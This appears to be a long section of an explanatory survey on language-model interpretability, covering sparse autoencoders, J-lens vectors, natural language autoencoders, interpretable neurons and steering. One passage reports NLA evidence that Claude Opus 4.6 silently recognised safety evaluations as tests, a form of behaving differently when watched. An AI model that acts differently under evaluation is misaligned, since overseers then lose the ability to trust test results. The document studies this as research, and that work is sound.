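The penalty also shrinks the strengths, here from 3 to 2.5 or 2. A *TopK* SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. With k = 1 it would rebuild (3, 1) as (3, 0), and with k = 2 it would rebuild (3, 1) exactly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes a few dozen active features as typical. It also says that training can't improve the features TopK leaves out, so some never become active. To revive these "dead" features, training periodically adds a second task of rebuilding the activation from dead features alone.

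### Counts from trained autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, on average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token position, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. One feature of the largest SAE responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

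The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. By this measure, 2% of the smallest SAE's features were dead, 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's 34 million, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. Some of the dead features may stand for concepts too rare to appear in the sample. Larger SAEs also had features for rarer concepts, so the number of features learned depends on the size of the SAE and isn't a count of the concepts Sonnet knows.

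More recent SAEs for open models are much smaller. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B for *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used SAEs to study spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Study | Features | Active per position | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | at least 65% |
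| Llama-3.1-8B | Bhalla and colleagues | about 33,000 and 66,000 | 64, 128 or 256 | over 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | about 115,000 | 219 to 301 | over 99% |

The last column doesn't rank the SAEs by quality. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, so that figure is their cutoff for inclusion. The Qwen SAEs were trained on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of very similar exercises, which are much easier to rebuild than general text. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), SAEs with 9,216 live features explained 63% of the variance in Gemma 3 1B. Ready-made SAEs also exist for newer models. For example, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) cites the Qwen team's Qwen-Scope collection for Qwen3.5.

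### Choices that change the count

Researchers often choose the number of active features when they train an SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each, at six target levels of sparsity. A TopK SAE with k = 64 has 64 active features at every position, whether the token is a full stop or the last word of a complicated argument. In an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty, the number varies from position to position, but the penalty weight λ still controls the average.

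The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained can come from many concepts. Suppose an activation consists of one concept at strength 8 and 36 others at strength 1, all perpendicular. Its squared length is 64 + 36 = 100. An SAE that finds only the strong concept explains 64% of the squared length but misses 36 of the 37 concepts. A figure like the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence of what share of the concepts the SAE found.

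Some of the counted features aren't informative. Bhalla and colleagues mention features that are active on almost every input. If ten of 64 active features are always on, only 54 distinguish this position from others. Many others track grammar or a specific token, which matters for predicting text but is rarely what a researcher wants to know.

The count also depends on how much text it covers. An SAE with 50 active features per position produces 10,000 entries for a 200-token answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a way to shorten this list by averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. With 50 active features per turn, the same answer has only 50 entries.

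The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging keeps the theme of a turn but loses its wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

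### One curved concept, many features

An SAE can only add up straight directions, so a concept that lies on a curve takes several features. The weekdays, for example, lie on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). An SAE could learn seven features, each pointing at one day, so that only one is active at a time. It could also learn four features that point right, left, up and down. Tuesday would then be 0.62 units of "right" and 0.78 of "up", so two features would be active for one concept.

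Bhalla and colleagues call the arrangement with one feature per day *shattering* and the one with shared coordinates *compact capture*. *Dilution* is an intermediate case in which many features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs shattered the shapes when very few features could be active, came closest to compact capture with about four, and showed dilution with more. The sparsity setting therefore affects what kind of features an SAE learns as well as how many are active.

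Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that rebuilding a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Most SAEs had some features for the last digit of a year and others for the decade, so 1987 could activate a feature for years ending in 7 and several for the 1980s. On the temperature curve, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was at one end and a feature for extreme heat was at the other.

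One remedy is to count groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues recorded which features were active in each activation, with s = 1 for active and s = −1 for inactive, and fitted a formula from physics, the Ising model, to these patterns:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of gᵢsᵢ)

The number g accounts for how often a feature is active in general, so a feature that is always active doesn't seem related to every other feature. J is positive for two features that tend to be active together and negative for two that exclude each other, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would under shattering. A large J of either sign is evidence that the two features belong to one concept.

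In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, J separated the three groups clearly. The cosines between the features' directions did not separate them clearly, which makes sense because features can describe the same circle and still have perpendicular directions, as "right" and "up" do. Applied to a whole SAE, the method also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

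Curved concepts may also help explain why different SAEs find different features. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* examined 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and found a related feature in the 34-million-feature SAE for only seven. If a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, two SAEs can both describe it well with different features.

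### Autoencoders trained on random models

An SAE can also find features that look interpretable in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In one set of copies, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.

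The researchers then used a common test of whether features are interpretable. A language model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes an explanation, such as "names of bridges". It is then given texts with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the larger Pythia models, features from random and trained copies scored about equally well, and the SAEs' reconstructions were of similar quality. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a token occurred, and explanations of the resulting features did little better than chance.

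Judging by the control, the likely cause is that even a random network gives a word a similar activation each time it occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a word such as "bridge", and "the word 'bridge'" is then an accurate explanation of that feature. The features of random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The interpretability scores also differed more in the smallest models than in the largest.

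Heap and colleagues set the number of active features to 32 for both trained and random models, so that number could not have revealed the difference between them. Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, which the identity of a token can't explain, so the result doesn't mean that all SAE features are artefacts. But a good score for interpretability or reconstruction doesn't show that training produced the features unless the same SAE does worse on a random copy of the model.

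### Counting words in the J-space

SAEs pick up anything that helps rebuild an activation. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a narrower list, with one vector for each token a model could say. The July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used this list to count the words that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has ready for use. It defines the *J-space* as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. Real activations lie outside this set, so the researchers looked for the sum of K vectors closest to each activation, then repeated the search with larger values of K.

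A larger K always allows a fit at least as good, so the count needs a stopping rule. The vocabulary is large enough that some J-lens vectors will line up with part of the activation by chance. To account for this, the researchers repeated the procedure with an equally long list of random directions. They stopped at the K where adding another J-lens vector improved the fit by less than adding another random direction did.

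By this rule, the median number of active J-lens vectors was about 25 in the layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth, and close to zero in the first third. The active vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Even so, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position sharply lowered accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, to almost zero in the most extensive version. It affected the prediction of ordinary text much less.

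Several vectors can represent the same concept, so 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts. To count concepts more directly, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they used the J-lens to rank the whole vocabulary, and counted a word from the list as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any middle layer.

In a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and this number stayed level as the list grew. In any single layer, only one or two were present. When a word is missing at a comma, the model can still use attention to fetch information from the position where the word appeared.

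Lists of related words gave a very different result. After just the word "shark", the top words already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list from one category, nearly all 80 words were present, including those that had not yet appeared. (More than 25 can be present because each layer has its own top 25.) Since the model can't be remembering words that haven't appeared, the activation more likely represents the category, with a vector that overlaps with the J-lens vectors of the category's members.

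The concepts present changed when the words in the list changed category. After eight animals, a single colour word replaced most of the animals with colours. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed for its whole block and vanished within a few words of the next, so time alone doesn't remove a category. The model could also hold two concepts at one position when told to think about both, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

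### How the counts fit together

An SAE and the J-lens can give different counts for the same activation. Suppose the token is a comma in a list of animals, and an SAE finds features there for the comma, for being inside a list, for English text, for an expected noun and for animals. Only the animal feature has much to do with words the model might say, so it may align with dozens of J-lens vectors while the other four align with hardly any. The SAE count is then five concepts, while the J-lens count is dozens of words that all express the animal concept.

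*Verbalizable Representations* reports a similar division in Claude. Only a small fraction of SAE features pointed close to the J-space, and the rest were largely grammar and bookkeeping features. Counts of a few hundred active SAE features, about 25 J-lens vectors, and one or two unrelated words at a single layer can therefore be compatible. The figures also come from different models and use different thresholds. An SAE feature counts at any strength above zero, a J-lens vector has to beat random directions, and a list word has to outrank nearly the whole vocabulary.

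Which count to use depends on the question. Every active vector causes interference, including those for commas, so SAE counts are closer to the number to use in the capacity calculations. A few hundred active features is more than the roughly 60 that a simple threshold could separate in 4,096 dimensions, but that estimate assumed equal strengths, and weak features cause little interference. The J-space count is more relevant to what a model could report or use in a chain of reasoning.

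### Describing an activation in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, whereas SAE features and J-lens vectors describe it with entries from a fixed list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models, each from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The other, the *reconstructor*, computes an activation from the description alone. The prompt specifies four or five short passages, so the experimenter again chooses the number of themes in a description.

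Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one, h′. If both have length 1, this distance is

|h − h′|² = 2(1 − cos(h, h′))

which is the form that *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses. The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

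A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5, the FVE is 0.6.

These formulas don't require the description to make sense. In early experiments, some NLAs' descriptions became garbled while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original texts and described what a model would need to keep track of. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded descriptions that led to good reconstructions and penalized moving too far from the initial style. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

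The verbalizer could still encode information in its choice of words rather than their meaning. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to tell this activation from others. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the description can still be false, just as "the guest with the champagne" can pick out the right person at a party even if the glass contains sparkling water. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) can't establish that the description is true, because training improves that same quantity, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language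 Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

Some of the descriptions from the Claude NLAs contained false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly level during training, although the reconstructions improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring positions were more often true.

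Claims about what the model believes are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. In 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations, NLA descriptions of more than 5% of transcripts included the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model's own output never included this claim. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the claims were true. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represents only the format of a test would change in the same way. Because the verbalizer is also a language model, it may infer "this is a test" from such an activation.

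Editing a description and using the edit to change the model's activation gives stronger evidence. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that Opus 4.6 was preparing to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the activation. The model then stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit had the expected effect on the output, but this doesn't confirm the other claims in the original description.

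NLAs can still reveal information that is hard to get by asking the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's period. With almost every wording of the questions, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

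Running an NLA at every position of a long text takes a lot of compute. Averaging the activations over neighbouring positions reduces the number of runs. In tests, this helped to detect made-up answers, whose traces were spread over many positions, but made it harder to detect a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of a reply.

Training an NLA for longer doesn't reliably make it more useful. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the reconstructions got better, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem. A final 50 steps with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using both throughout training made them vague.

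## Deciding between neurons and learned features as the units

To explain what a model does, an analyst has to break its computation into parts and say what each part does. These parts can be the model's own neurons or features learned by a second model, as in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar methods. For several years, most researchers preferred learned features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But in 2026, four studies argued that most neurons in current models can be interpreted.

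The choice between neurons and learned features matters because learned features rebuild a model's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation at one layer, the model usually predicts text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation in terms of those features may therefore leave out much of what the original model does. Using neurons avoids this reconstruction error because they are part of the model itself.

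### The case against neurons

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The same network also seemed to spread a car feature across a group of neurons for dogs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons.

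A network can distinguish concepts that share a neuron. Suppose neuron 1 responds to cats and cars and neuron 2 responds only to cats, so a cat produces the activations (1, 1) and a car produces (1, 0). Neuron 1 alone can't distinguish them, but a later layer can detect cars by subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's. Nothing is in superposition here, because the two neurons represent only two concepts. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing the two.

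Neurons seemed even harder to interpret in language models than in image models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. It rated how well a person could explain neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for GPT-2's neurons and found only about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

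Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and helped find the car-and-dog circuit in 2019. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers in the field, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most current language models use *gated* neurons, which take two dot products with the residual stream h:

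activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h), where SiLU(x) = x × σ(x)

The vectors g and u are two sets of input weights, σ is the logistic function, and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. If g · h = 2, the gate is open and SiLU gives 1.76. With u · h = −3, the activation is −5.3, so the neuron subtracts 5.3w. If g · h = −2, SiLU gives −0.24, and with the same u · h the activation is only 0.7.

A neuron can therefore push the stream towards w in one context and away from it in another, and the two effects may have different meanings. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its *poles* and describe each separately.

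Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what a neuron adds, by reading its output vector w with the J-lens. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about the evangelist John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name. The sign of the output vector is also easy to get wrong. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector to read is −w.

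Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The moved outputs mostly kept roughly the same meaning, which suggests that concept vectors carry over between layers better than the logit lens's noisy early results imply, though the exceptions are a reason to check each layer.

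The 1% figure is about outputs. The John neuron passes this test even though it fires for unrelated reasons. The J-lens also describes vectors only in words the model could say, so it could miss a second contribution that no word describes, such as an instruction to later layers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons cause each neuron activation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later neurons use it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one with much larger effects than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Cammarata co-authored this study, so the two Goodfire results are not independent.

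Learned features need the same care. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that affect the model's behaviour differently, even though both fire on the word "green", mainly in computer code, and both promote words related to green.

### Neurons with several related jobs

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also do minor jobs close to the main one. Around 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

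A neuron's minor jobs come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. As training continues, the neuron starts to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated unless you know about "diy".

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. In a comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a neuron that responds to heat and to two gases mixing. The neuron measures entropy, which rises in both cases, but someone who has never heard of entropy would think it responds to two unrelated things.

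Cammarata also reinterprets the classic image examples, in which InceptionV1 seems to store its car feature among dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron should recover the feature, as the subtraction does in the example with two neurons. Cammarata found no neuron that reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit that recovers a feature this way. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but Cammarata found no neuron that responded to unrelated concepts.

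This is good evidence that weak architecture caused much of the mess in one famous network. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts than an image classifier does. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who replied to the essay, objects that many of its experiments compress a layer very strongly, in one case to ten neurons. Superposition works only with many dimensions, so we shouldn't expect it in a ten-neuron layer, where random directions have a typical cosine of 0.32. Heimersheim accepts that neurons may serve fewer unrelated functions than researchers used to think, and considers recursive generalization a useful idea.

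### Following a calculation through neurons

Even readable neurons would be of little use if every task involved all of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for a simple task. The model had to match a verb to its subject, continuing "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For this sentence pattern and each of three harder ones, they selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 other pairs.

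A *circuit* is the set of parts that carries out a task. To test one, the researchers replaced the activations of all other parts with their averages and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means that averages replace every part. If the preference for the right verb is 4 points in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0 with nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also replaced the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the preference.

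About 200 neurons, roughly the number of SAE features the same task requires, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons, and a less accurate method for estimating how much each part matters. Using the output made circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues instead multiplied the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the preference with respect to that activation, holding the gates and attention weights fixed while calculating the slope.

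Grammatical agreement is an easy case, so the researchers also tried 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't alter the top answer. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

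These results confirm that individual neurons can carry out recognisable steps. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and the researchers chose them because they made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group and describe them.

### How cutoffs and text samples change the results

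The share of neurons that respond to only one concept depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activations for these are 10, 4 and 2. It responds to one concept with a cutoff of 5, two with a cutoff of 3, and three with a cutoff of 1. An analyst could also count all three as one concept, "the age of steamships".

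Cammarata acknowledges that such choices affect the figures. In small sets examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. This standard is looser than requiring one main job, since a pole with two related jobs also meets it. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles. Errors in the tools can lower it. Some activations of the Titanic neuron seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

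Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they barely affect the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides its MLPs into many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%. Under an early scaling law from OpenAI, in which loss falls with the 0.05th power of training compute, this is roughly equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute. That is a noticeable drop in performance, but far smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for SAEs.

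A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert, which every token also passes through and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share kept to 12% for the same rise in loss.

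The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token position to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still grew, because larger models have many more neurons.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per position | Increase |
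|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. That smaller count is for choosing between two forms of a verb, with all other neurons held at their averages, while the counts in the table are for predicting any next token, with the other neurons switched off. The table's counts mean that a complete account of a single prediction would involve very many neurons, even if every one had a clear label.

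How selective a neuron looks also depends on the text it is tested on. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the model sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent simplicity came from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

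Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their activity. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. In a harder test, they used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

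Heimersheim worries that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete account of it. Rare functions are especially easy to miss. If one comes up once in a million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 90% chance of not containing it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing descriptions on unusual inputs, including nonsense, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around the model's safety training. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, which matter to anyone looking for dangerous behaviour.

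### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Even if every neuron had one clear function, the residual stream could still contain many overlapping concepts. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*. Each neuron adds its vector to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors have to share directions or overlap.

Many neurons are active at the same time. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons at one token position, or roughly 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, while its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. The number of concepts present is probably much lower than the number of neurons, because many neurons can push in similar directions. An SAE might describe their combined effect with a single feature, which is one reason SAEs list hundreds of features where a neuron-level analysis would list thousands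 of neurons.

Neurons can each detect a single concept even when the residual stream carries more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three neurons detect cats, cars and bridges, and add the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) to a two-dimensional stream. When the cat and bridge neurons both fire with strength 2, the stream is (1, −1.74). A later neuron that reads the cat direction gets 1 instead of 2, because the bridge vector interferes. One that reads the car direction gets −2, which its gate can suppress.

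In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects roughly this arrangement, with superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, in large models that use most of their capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs to save space much more than the MLPs do, and that superposition in both would create too much interference. The burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than neurons.

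Heimersheim still thinks that superposition among neurons is more likely than not. In the reply, Heimersheim distinguishes storing more concepts than there are dimensions from *computation in superposition*, which means computing more functions than there are neurons. Language models seem to look up more facts and carry out more separate calculations than they have neurons, and Heimersheim doesn't see how they could do this if each neuron computed only one function.

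Part of the answer may be that a model can use neurons with general roles in combination. A thousand neurons form almost 500,000 pairs, so pairs could distinguish far more facts than there are neurons. Shone and Dunlap found some support for this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. However, each neuron would belong to about a thousand pairs, and its contribution would have to be useful in all of them. This works well for facts with something in common, such as facts about two athletes who play the same sport, but less well for arbitrary ones, such as telephone numbers. Nobody has yet tested whether combinations of readable neurons can account for all the knowledge in a large model.

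### Which unit to use

Neurons are a good first choice for tracing how a model reaches a particular answer. They need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and carry out the MLPs' calculations. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new method for learning features with neurons. Because these neurons are only in the MLPs, a complete explanation also has to cover attention.

Neurons are also useful for comparing two versions of a model. Fine-tuning keeps the same set of neurons, so an analyst can compare each one before and after. An SAE trained on the original model, however, may fit the fine-tuned one poorly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neuron comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

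A classifier trained on labelled examples is usually the better tool for detecting a concept that already has a name. In the same study, neurons chosen without labels generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons are therefore most useful for detection when there are no labelled examples.

Learned features and J-lens vectors are more convenient than neurons for summarising what an activation contains. A few dozen features are much easier to read than a list of thousands of active neurons, which also leaves out what the embedding and attention contribute. If a concept in the summary seems to matter, the analyst can go back to the neurons to find out where it came from and which later calculations use it.

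## Changing a concept while the model runs

After finding a concept in an activation, a researcher can change the concept there and let the model continue running. If the output changes to match, later layers probably use the concept. *Steering* uses the same operations to change a model's behavior without retraining it. The crudest method adds the same vector to every activation. More precise methods measure how much of a concept is present before changing it, replace it with another concept, or move the activation along the curve where related values lie.

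### Adding a concept

The simplest operation adds a multiple of the concept vector v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α weakens the concept. If the vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and an activation is (2, 0.4, 5), adding α = 3 times the vector gives (5, 0.4, 5).

The right strength α depends on the length of the activations, which differs between layers. In Deng's measurements of Qwen3.5-4B, the length rose from 2.1 after the first layer to 84.7 after the last. Adding a vector of length 5 would overwhelm an early activation but barely change a late one, so it makes sense to choose α relative to the typical length at the layer where the vector is added.

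Addition works well for simple habits of writing. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from the J-lens vectors of a few words related to the desired behaviour. These vectors could make the model write everything in capitals. For complex behaviours that a few words can't describe, they were unreliable and the model tended to make things up.

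Adding a concept's vector doesn't always make the model say the word for that concept immediately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what the thought was. The researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the prompt. The model named lightning only when it reached the part of its answer where it had to identify the thought. It also reported other planted concepts in most trials.

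Plain addition pushes just as hard where the concept is already strong as where it is absent. The strength can instead depend on the activation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this when researchers asked it to improve the maths of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often got stuck repeating itself. GPT-6 Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and edited the output weights of some MLP blocks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that this edit is a form of steering. If a weight matrix W receives the input a, its output after such an edit is

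Wa + (s · a)v

The push is always along v, and the "sensing vector" s determines how large it is at each position. Because the push, (sᵀa)v, is linear in a, replacing the weight matrix W with W + vsᵀ makes it a permanent part of the model. Wang and colleagues got better results by training s.

### Removing a concept

Subtracting a fixed multiple of v takes too much of the concept out of some activations and too little out of others. *Projecting out* the concept subtracts exactly what the activation has along v:

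h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

For the cat vector and the activation (2, 0.4, 5), this gives (0, 0.4, 5), which has a dot product of zero with the cat vector.

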